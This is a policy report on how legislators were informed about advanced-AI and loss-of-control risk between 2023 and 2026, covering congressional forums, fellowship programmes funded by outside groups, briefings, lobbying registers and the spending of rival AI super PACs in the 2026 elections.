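Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, brought scientists from the United States, Canada and China together to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) dates the event to the evening of Wednesday 29 April. I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua University institute whose dean took part, gives 30 April, probably because it was already Thursday morning in Beijing. Sanders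 chaired the event himself and streamed it live from the Capitol for about 75 minutes, but it was not a formal hearing.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the audience that companies were "basically summoning an alien species" and might build superintelligence within five years, according to Responsible Statecraft. The panel also included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute. Most of the criticism was about the guest list. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to including Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could talk to each other.

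Sanders ran the event himself, so he could choose the witnesses without anyone's agreement. But this also meant that no opposing party called a sceptic and no committee had to respond.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warning that alarmed Congress most was made on X rather than at a hearing. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, were calling for action.

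Some of their proposals resembled what witnesses had suggested in 2023. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a kill switch into AI systems, much as Russell had recommended. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a select committee on AI. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but still supported the select committee. The member said it would be a waste for their own staff to learn about AI in depth when another panel could do it for them.

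The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, which left little time for hearings, and Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Sanders held a private briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that Tegmark, who had been due to speak at the briefing, wanted an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves new medicines. Marcus had proposed the same model to Kennedy three years earlier.

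A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

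### Do companies warn of danger to protect themselves?

Critics argue that company heads have commercial reasons to warn about their own products. If the government responds with licences and compulsory tests, large companies can pay for them but small competitors cannot. Talk of extinction also makes the product sound powerful. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules or the agency meant to restrain it.

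Marcus raised the danger of regulatory capture in May 2023, while testifying next to Altman. He said rules could be for show, and so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Hawley told the same hearing that agencies usually come under the influence of the businesses they oversee, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. In 2024, the Lords committee thought the risk of capture was real and growing because officials depended on the industry for expertise.

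How heavily licensing would burden smaller developers depends on where the rules begin. Suppose a safety review costs $10 million. It would add a tenth to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but make a $1 million model eleven times as expensive. Altman asked senators to exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from licensing, and to set the threshold by a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. Under such a threshold, the owner of the cheaper model would pay nothing. That answers much of the objection to licensing, provided someone keeps the threshold up to date.

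Bengio and Russell, neither of whom ran an AI company, described loss of control more fully than Altman or Amodei did. Toner and Saunders criticised OpenAI under oath, and Coxon gave up shares to speak. These witnesses can still be wrong, and they may gain attention or influence, but a plan to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from competitors does not explain their testimony.

The companies' later behaviour also fits the theory badly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures only for models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have spared most of their small rivals. Blumenthal complained that year that technology companies always favour regulation, "just not that regulation". Altman's change of position in 2025 does suggest that his support for licensing depended on the political climate, but a company that wanted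 licences to shut out competitors would have kept asking for them.

The argument resumed in November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, put evaluators inside them, and let the government block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

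Sacks has a point about the assessments and testing, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a new competitor. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would bind whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic, and give the others two or three months to catch up. Amodei's opposition to a general pause is more convenient for him, since a pause would stop Anthropic's main business.

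Whether such a law protected the public or the companies would depend a good deal on who did the testing. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told Altman in 2023 that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had their own scientists.

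## Briefings, fellowships and campaign money outside the hearing room

Congress has partly made up for its shortage of scientists by borrowing them as policy fellows. Outside organizations pay their salaries, which a 1970 law allows. Fellowships, private briefings, closed meetings and campaign money are all less well documented than hearings. Critics argue that rich donors used fellows to turn Congress's attention toward the risk of losing control of AI and away from everyday harms.

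### How a fellowship works

Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. TechCongress (2026) reported that 16 fellows arrived that January and spent three weeks learning how bills and committees work. Senior fellows receive $96,750 for the year (TechCongress, *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*).

Fellows do much the same work as regular aides. TechCongress says its fellows write legislation, prepare hearings and investigations, build coalitions, and educate members and staff. A fellow who prepares a hearing can suggest witnesses and questions, so the fellow's ideas may appear in the transcript under a senator's name.

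TechCongress says it takes no money from companies, that no funder supplies more than 20% of its budget, and that funders have no say in choosing fellows. It also avoids applicants with narrow policy agendas. These rules make it hard for any one donor to steer the programme, though a foundation that funds it can still have strong views about AI, and the foundation's money may come from a technology fortune.

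The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs a similar fellowship for specialists in AI and biotechnology. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes placements of up to two years in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and a network of more than 100 other fellows and alumni. Fellows earn $113,000 a year, according to the funding directory Grantable. Horizon picks and trains the fellows, then helps them find an office that will take them.

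### The dispute over Horizon

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, an organization it had effectively created. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had long worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival.

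Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought the licences for advanced AI that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed would protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the funder's ties to industry. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Stretton said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

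Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and did not buy any shares. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Levine also argued that rules on the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Critics disputed this.

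Politico found an August 2022 document that complicates the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. This suggests that Horizon's founders hoped to attract people who worried about catastrophe but did not require fellows to share that worry.

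The investigation established that the network had access, but found much less evidence that it changed anyone's priorities. Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI. The House science committee said its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, which included innovation and competitiveness. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Sam Altman had publicly proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May, so even if the fellow was helping, the office had at least one other source for the idea.

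Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, tried to persuade congressional staff more directly. In April 2023 he wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 staff members from both parties. He asked the recipients of his email to keep the document and his name off the internet, and the public could not have learned of the proposal from a hearing transcript. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, but said that funders could not influence its analysis.

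The charge against Horizon has the same weakness as the one against the consultancies. Critics such as Raji would need to show that attention to control risk replaced attention to bias, and there is little evidence of that in the later record. Congress did not pass the licensing plan, and the House task force's long report of December 2024 had no chapter on control risk. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, but a year later he told Politico that he would need to know what specific harm he was trying to stop before legislating. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying against strict rules on advanced models.

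Horizon has since drawn on more donors, though it still depends on a few. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage charitable funds for other people, so the tax filings don't show who originally supplied nearly half the total.

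### Courses and private briefings

Universities offer shorter training. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, has run a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. The institute's donors include Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI and a director of Microsoft. When an outside body pays for a staff member's trip, congressional ethics rules require approval beforehand and a public report afterwards of who travelled, who paid and how much. These reports contain little about what the staff learned.

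In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed legislators individually on the danger of superintelligent AI. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez described the work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she met more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, roughly a third of them MPs, a third peers, and the rest members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech.

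The group asked legislators to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems and warning that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, a large number for a subject that the Lords committee of 2018 had set aside. This suggests that many members will take the risk of losing control of AI seriously when someone explains it to them.

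ControlAI's meetings with members are weaker evidence of what Parliament as a whole knew or believed, because the person who judged the members' knowledge was also trying to persuade them. Members who accept a meeting may already be worried, and signing does not commit them to vote for a bill. ControlAI could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which members to approach first, as Zelizer did, and then comparing their parliamentary questions with those of members it had not yet approached.

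### What lobbying registers count

American lobbyists have to report their clients, the subjects they raised and the total they received or spent. OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles these reports, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million.

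The number of organisations lobbying on AI is a better guide to interest in the subject than to the amount of money behind it. A hospital chain that mentions AI once counts the same as OpenAI. If a company spends $5 million lobbying on ten subjects, including AI, its report lists only the total, not the share spent on AI. Even an AI company's total may include lobbying on energy, taxes or immigration.

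Much of the effort to persuade legislators does not appear in lobbying registers. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes how the industry's 2025 campaign also used non-profit groups and advertising worth millions of dollars. Think-tank staff who brief Congress usually do not register as lobbyists. In Britain, the statutory register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for a client, so a company's own employee or a campaigner from ControlAI can brief an MP without appearing in it.

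### The Senate's closed forums

The AI Insight Forums that Schumer and his three colleagues held in late 2023 were a hybrid of a hearing and a private briefing. The senators closed all nine sessions to the press and the public. Before the first session, Axios (2023) reported complaints about a format that kept other senators from questioning the speakers. That restriction removed one of the main advantages of a hearing, the chance for a sceptical member to press a witness who gives a vague answer.

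In his opening remarks, Schumer called the guests "a very balanced group". The best-known were heads of technology companies, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Altman and Elon Musk. But the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* described the presence of Raji and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, as important.

Business had a smaller share of the guests at the session on catastrophic risk than at the one on national security, where senators discussed competition with China, military uses of AI and how to hire technical staff. Miller called the national security session perhaps the least balanced of the nine, because two civil liberties groups and one union were the only counterweights to the technology and defence industries.

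The Senate's AI forums covered the risk of losing control of AI. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists Yoshua Bengio, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied control risk for two decades. It also lists Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, so the senators heard from a firm that opposed strict rules. Axios (2023) reported that one participant that week warned in writing of "loss-of-control scenarios" if companies built AI smarter than people without understanding it better.

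In May 2024 the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published a plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, with a list of the forums' guests and links to the guests' written statements. The forums therefore left more of a record than most private meetings, though not of what anyone said in reply. The plan's most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year. The senators had heard from company heads and people who feared extinction, and they agreed most easily on this research funding, which both scientists and companies wanted. IBM's chief executive praised the plan, but most of the reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) were critical.

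### A group chat for state legislators

Legislators can also inform each other. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, founded a private Signal group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators." Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* that it had nine members, none of them Republicans, from seven states, including California, Illinois and Colorado.

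Bores said that lobbyists were going from state to state, "sometimes saying different things to different people". Members of the chat could compare what they had heard, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California said she used it to check whether the lobbyists' claims were consistent and to find out "what is real". Monique Priestley of Vermont said that often only one or two people in a state legislature worked on AI bills, against some of the largest companies in the world. The chat had no staff, but it gave these legislators a little of the help that a legislative support agency might provide.

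The chat also affected New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI that Bores and his co-sponsor were working on. The bill had a section on audits by outside experts, which Bores by then considered too weak. Other members of the chat feared that lobbyists would cite the section elsewhere as the most that any state should require, so the sponsors took it out and saved the subject for another bill.

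The public learned of this only because the members chose to talk about it. The decision may have been sensible, but legislators in other states influenced a New York law through messages that no New York voter could read. People would rightly criticize a company that did the same.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Bores then ran for Congress and became the main target of a new kind of political spending, by AI super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November 2026. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

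Most of the campaign money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The figures below are from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which draw on federal filings. The figures for Public First leave out some of its spending on the general election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Lighter rules, and one federal framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
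| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent group; Dario Amodei and five Anthropic staff, $3.2 million together |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in 14 or more races |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores |
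| Linked group that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

In 2018, Greg Brockman told House members that machines might pursue goals their makers had specified wrongly. By 2026, he was one of the largest donors to the campaign for lighter rules. This does not prove he had changed his mind about the danger, because he had also told the members that no new agency was needed.

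*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. This limits the company's role less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for the group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns. On the other side, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

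Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated its main opponent, but Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had spent more on the race and lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

In November, the candidate Leading the Future had spent the most on in a competitive race also lost. The group had spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans in Colorado, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. But Rhett Marques, whom Public First had helped in an Alabama primary, lost to the sitting Democrat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election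 goes sideways*, also reported that four Republican Senate candidates supported by a third AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, lost.

These losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI policy, since Democrats did well that night against Republicans of many kinds. The victories are even weaker evidence. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Money spent this way may still earn a grateful member's attention. Sitting members who saw $8.2 million spent against Bores could also learn, whatever the result, that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them.

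On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Altman had said in October that the industry's political spending was clearly not working. The industry's allies had been more confident earlier in the year, when Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* described plans for another group, the Innovation Council, to support candidates who back President Trump's AI policy.

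### The same tests for both sides

Disclosure and interest are reasonable tests for any outside source of help, whether or not it warns about control risk.

| Source of help | What a legislator gets | What the public can find out | What those paying may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lobbyists | Research, draft bills, news of how firms will react | Clients, subjects and total spending | Rules that suit the company |
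| TechCongress | A technologist for a year | Who the fellows are, and the limits on funders | More technical skill in Congress |
| Horizon | A specialist for up to two years | Who the fellows are, but not every original donor | Expertise, and for some donors more attention to catastrophe |
| ControlAI | A briefing and a statement to sign | Who signed, and the group's own account | Binding rules on powerful AI |
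| Both super PAC networks | Help in an election, or opposition | Donors to the super PACs, but not to the linked groups | Members who share their view of regulation |

Neither side does well on disclosure. Company lobbyists have to name their clients every three months, but a think tank circulating a draft law does not have to. Anyone can look up which office a Horizon fellow works in, but lobbying registers do not list the offices a lobbyist visited. Both super PAC networks have a partner that can keep its donors secret.

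Companies have the clearer financial interest, since a rule that delays a product costs them money. Moskovitz's promise to give away his profits from Anthropic removes much of his personal financial motive, though he could still be wrong about which dangers matter. Anthropic has ties to both sides. It sells AI, its staff worry openly about losing control of it, and it funds a campaign for stronger rules, which might also hurt its rivals. A legislator who accepted money or advice only from people without a stake would have to turn away the main funders of both networks.

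The kind of help legislators receive matters, as well as who pays for it. A briefing takes an hour, while a full-time fellow works about 2,000 hours a year, so if lobbying works mainly as research help, a fellowship gives a legislator much more than a briefing does. But unlike a lobbyist, who answers to a client, a fellow answers to the member's senior staff. Legislators learn almost nothing about AI itself from campaign money, only which positions will attract supporters or opponents.

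Stretton proposed that fellows not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Congress could apply this rule evenly to companies and foundations, but few organisations would pay for an AI specialist if they had no interest in AI policy, so offices would lose the fellows while lobbyists continued to visit. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked instead for full disclosure of where fellows come from, which would let offices keep their fellows. Zwetsloot said he would prefer Congress to hire enough permanent experts that it no longer needed programmes like his.
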